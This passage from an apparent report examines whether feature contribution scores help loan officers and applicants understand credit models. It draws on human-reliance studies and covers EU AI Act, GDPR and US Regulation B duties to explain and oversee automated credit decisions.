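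A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 also supports asking reviewers for their own judgement first. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians diagnosed skin conditions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view. Explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, while clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The explanations were similar images, heat maps and generated text, so the study is better evidence about the order of the steps than about bar charts of contribution scores.

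Deciding first does not eliminate over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues' participants gave their own answers first and still switched to the AI's answer in a third of the disagreements where the AI was wrong. Deciding first also takes time and effort, as Fok and Weld point out, so a lender might require it only for cases near the cut-off. Recording the first answers also gives the lender the data it needs to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for its own staff.

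### Showing uncertainty and missing information

Contribution scores don't show how much evidence supports a prediction. Tree A's risk of 0.60 comes from 40 past loans and has a 95% range of roughly 43% to 75%. Its risk of 0.20 comes from only ten loans and has a 95% range of roughly 3% to 56%. A note such as "based on 10 similar loans" would take less space than a bar chart and would show the officer which predictions most need checking.

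There is little evidence yet that such notes change decisions, and the no-effect rating for uncertainty comes from a single study. However, Fok and Weld report that highlighted words in a text-rating task were no more helpful than the AI's confidence. If a confidence figure helps as much as an explanation, a developer has little reason to show contribution bars.

It may be more useful to tell reviewers what information the model lacks. Before the Colorado trial, workers practised on examples in which the score should not determine their decision, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires them to investigate. The same trained workers handled families with and without scores, so the trial could not measure the training's effect. Still, the training is an easy precaution, and it addresses the main weakness of contribution charts, which is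 that they omit every fact the model never received.

### Models that people can read directly

A lender could also replace the tree ensemble with a model small enough to read. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using such models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. A separate explanation may misrepresent the model, so the reviewer has to question both the explanation and the prediction. Tree A fits in four rows, and anyone who reads them can see how a change in debt or income would affect the prediction. The contribution scores don't show this.

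Tests with people have been less encouraging. Fok and Weld cite two studies, one of them on apartment prices, in which people did not make significantly better decisions with readable models than with models that needed separate explanations. The Colorado screeners used a linear model, the kind that researchers often call readable, but its features confused them. For example, a child's age appeared both as a number and as several yes-or-no age groups, which could receive scores that seemed to contradict each other. The list of 461 features was also too long for most people to check a prediction against.

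Even a model that everyone understands can't separate the 16 borrowers who repaid from the 24 who defaulted. Being easy to understand helps more when someone has to check the model as a whole, because they can read all of its rules before anyone uses it.

### Specialists who study many cases

Finding faults in a model is a different job from reviewing one applicant. A specialist looking for faults can compare thousands of charts, knows how staff collected the data, and can look up how past cases ended. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help developers debug a model even if they rarely help with single decisions, and cite work that used explanations to uncover false patterns in trained models.

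A leaked feature contains information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction is made. Suppose a lender's data include the number of calls each borrower received from the collections team. Nearly all past defaulters received such calls, so the model looks excellent in tests. A new applicant has received none, so the chart shows a short bar that lowers the risk, and a loan officer would have no reason to question it. A specialist who plots the scores for all past loans would see that this feature dominates almost every predicted default. The call dates would then show that the calls came after the missed payments. The remedy is to remove the feature, retrain the model and test it on later loans.

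The missing dates of birth in Colorado need the same kind of investigation. The agency may have fewer details about parents it has had little contact with, in which case a missing date may partly indicate a short history with the agency. A specialist could check this by comparing records with and without the dates, but a screener with a few minutes for each case would not have time.

Faults can also appear after a model goes into use. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later data. A plot of the scores for one of the rooms revealed the fault, which wasn't clear from the model's overall error. These scores divided up the model's error instead of its prediction, so computing them required knowing how long each procedure had taken,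 which someone reviewing a live case doesn't yet know.

Reviewers can still help by reporting odd reasons to the people who maintain the model. The Colorado screeners thought the rerun tool would be more useful for supervisors reviewing past decisions than for teams making new ones. Screeners also feared that a display of similar past cases would bias live decisions, and county officials proposed using it afterwards to investigate unusual predictions.

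## Meeting legal duties to explain and oversee

European and American laws require some companies to explain a model's predictions, whether or not the explanations improve anyone's decisions. Depending on the law, the information goes to the organisation that uses the model, the person who oversees it or the person it affects. None of these laws mentions contribution scores, so a company has to work out whether a list of scores would satisfy each duty.

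### Instructions for the organisation that uses the system

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions that help deployers interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks to people's rights and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output (European Commission, *Article 13*).

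Contribution scores are an obvious way to provide that last item. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of this information. But the Act doesn't require every system to produce scores, and a chart that deployers can't interpret would not be enough. For Tree A, the instructions would have to explain that debt's +0.17 is in units of probability, that it compares the applicant with the average of 100 past borrowers, and that it doesn't show how far the risk would fall with less debt.

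Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 also requires providers to disclose retraining instability as a foreseeable circumstance. They cite point 3(b)(ii), but that covers circumstances affecting accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the risks to fundamental rights they describe come under point (iii). Point (vii), on information for interpreting the output, may be a simpler basis, because a deployer can't properly interpret the top-ranked feature without knowing that another training run could have ranked a different one first.

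### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The systems must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and contribution scores help mainly with one of them.

| Overseers must be able to | What contribution scores add |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | A little, when an absurd reason reveals a fault |
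| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Nothing, and in some experiments they raised confidence without improving accuracy |
| Interpret the output correctly, using the tools available | Direct help, if overseers know the baseline and the units |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Nothing, because this depends on authority and time |
| Intervene or stop the system | Nothing |

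The wording on over-reliance is weak because it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency. An on-screen warning might achieve that without changing any decisions. The general requirement of effective oversight is harder to meet with a warning or a chart.

The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* counts correct interpretation and awareness of automation bias among Article 14's key requirements. A provider could test interpretation by showing overseers Tree A's chart for the applicant with high debt and low income, then asking how far the risk would fall if the debt were low. The answer is 0.50, so anyone who says 0.17 has misread the score. To test for over-reliance, the provider could mix known wrong predictions into a set of past cases and count how many of the wrong ones overseers accept with and without the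 scores. The experiments have found little benefit from the scores, so a provider that offered only the chart would have weak evidence that oversight was effective.

### High-risk duties from December 2027

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the articles will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed them partly because technical standards were behind schedule.

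Systems already in use when the duties begin get further relief. If a private lender puts a credit model into service in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only if the lender later makes significant changes to the model's design. The amended article doesn't address routine retraining, which probably doesn't count if it leaves the design unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

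### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives some refused applicants a right to an explanation. The right applies when a company makes a decision solely by automated means and the decision significantly affects someone. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the duty to explain by having an officer sign off the result.

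The Court of Justice of the EU addressed what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought that she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

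The Court held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company couldn't use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. The explanation also had to let her understand the reasons well enough to contest the decision.

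The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Tree A's applicant with high debt and low income, and a lender that refuses anyone above 0.15, such an explanation might read:

> We refused your application because your debts are high. With low debts and the same income, you would have qualified. A higher income alone would not have been enough.

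The lender can write this explanation after running the model twice with changed data, but not from the contribution scores alone. The Court did not rule on contribution scores. A short list of them has some of the qualities it asked for, since it is concise and shows which data mattered. But without the cut-off and the comparison group, the applicant can't see why the lender refused or what would have changed the outcome. Scores are probably safer as a supplement to an explanation like the one above.

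Lawyers disagree about what the ruling requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes that companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, concludes that the company must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it. The judgment supports the second reading, because it cites official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to reveal the full algorithm. If the company believes the required information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

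### When a person makes the final decision

The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in one respect. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a loan officer is involved. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

A list of scores would show how the model reached 0.60, but not whether the officer was free to disagree, which cut-off applied or whether a bank letter influenced the outcome. A fuller answer would cover the model's estimate, the lender's limit, the officer's checks and why the officer accepted the estimate.

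*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must go further and let people spot possible breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, so that they can complain to the authorities. It relies on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which tied the content of an explanation to the rights it serves. The argument is reasonable, but Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the decision's main elements. On BEUC's reading, contribution scores would fall well short, because they don't show who oversaw the model or how the provider tested it.

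A legal opinion published by AlgoSoc argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide such a right, and the GDPR already contains an equivalent one. Article 86 could still matter most for decisions in which an officer exercises real judgement, since the GDPR right covers only automated decisions.

Lawmakers postponed some provisions in 2026, but not Article 86. For a private lender, this probably makes little difference before December 2027. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then, and the exemption for older systems appears to cover every credit model now in use.

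### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't simply write that the applicant's credit score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too opaque for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, a lender that couldn't explain a model's refusals could not lawfully use it to refuse people. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if its entries failed to describe the real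 reasons.

Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reported that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, the bureau did not question the documents' content in its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but could not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons.

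### Turning scores into stated reasons

Regulation B's official commentary describes two methods lenders can use to choose the reasons, and accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar. Both methods select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, taken either from all applicants or from those who only just qualified. For a scorecard that adds up points, an interventional contribution score is this same difference, apart from the sign. Lenders therefore have a good argument for using such scores with tree ensembles too. However, a tree ensemble has no separate points for each factor, so lenders can't apply the commentary's methods to it and compare the results.

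A lender could turn the scores into reasons as follows:

1. Compute interventional scores with the model version that made the decision, using applicants who only just qualified as the background.
2. Give features that measure nearly the same thing a single score.
3. Remove features that lowered the risk, and rank the rest.
4. Put the largest contributors into words, and rerun the model to check that each statement is true.

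For one refused applicant, the invented result in log-odds might be:

| Feature | Score | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances | +0.62 | Card balances too high |
| Salary and monthly pay, scored together | +0.38 | Income too low |
| Missed payments in the past year | +0.30 | Recent missed payments |
| Time at current address | +0.05 | None, because the contribution is minor |
| Length of credit history | −0.25 | None, because it counted in the applicant's favour |

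If the lender had scored salary and monthly pay separately, at +0.20 and +0.18, missed payments would have moved up to second place. Income would also have taken two places in the list, which matters because, according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The final check matters because a score can't show the direction of an effect. Suppose the model treats both unused and heavily used cards as signs of risk. An applicant who never uses a card could get a high score for card balances. Software that filled in a standard phrase would then wrongly state that the balances were too high.

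Even a correct list of reasons can mislead an applicant about what to change. With Tree A and a cut-off of 0.15, the applicant with high debt and low income would be told that both were reasons, although a higher income alone would not have reversed the refusal. The commentary's methods select factors by how far the applicant falls short, so this list would probably be acceptable.

### When retraining changes the reason

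Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which annual income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings, each could rank first about half the time. They conclude that the random seed alone could determine whether the lender's notice to the applicant names income as the main reason.

This overstates the legal problem in some cases. A notice that lists both features gives the same reasons whichever comes first. The reasons change only if one feature drops off the list, which could happen to a feature near the last place. If the lender computes the scores from the model used to refuse the applicant, the notice can still describe that decision accurately, even if an equally good model would have produced another reason. Whether an applicant should have to accept a reason that depends on chance is still debatable.

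Scores averaged over many retrained models are more stable, but they are hard to reconcile with a duty to give the actual reasons for a decision, or with the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. If retrained models give conflicting results for two features and the deployed model used both, listing both on the notice is safer than choosing one.

A more serious mistake would be to compute the reasons with a newer version of the model than the one used for the decision, because the notice could list a feature that had no effect on the refusal. The lender can avoid this by storing the model version, the background data and the scores with each decision. These records would also let it answer an applicant who complains after the model has changed.
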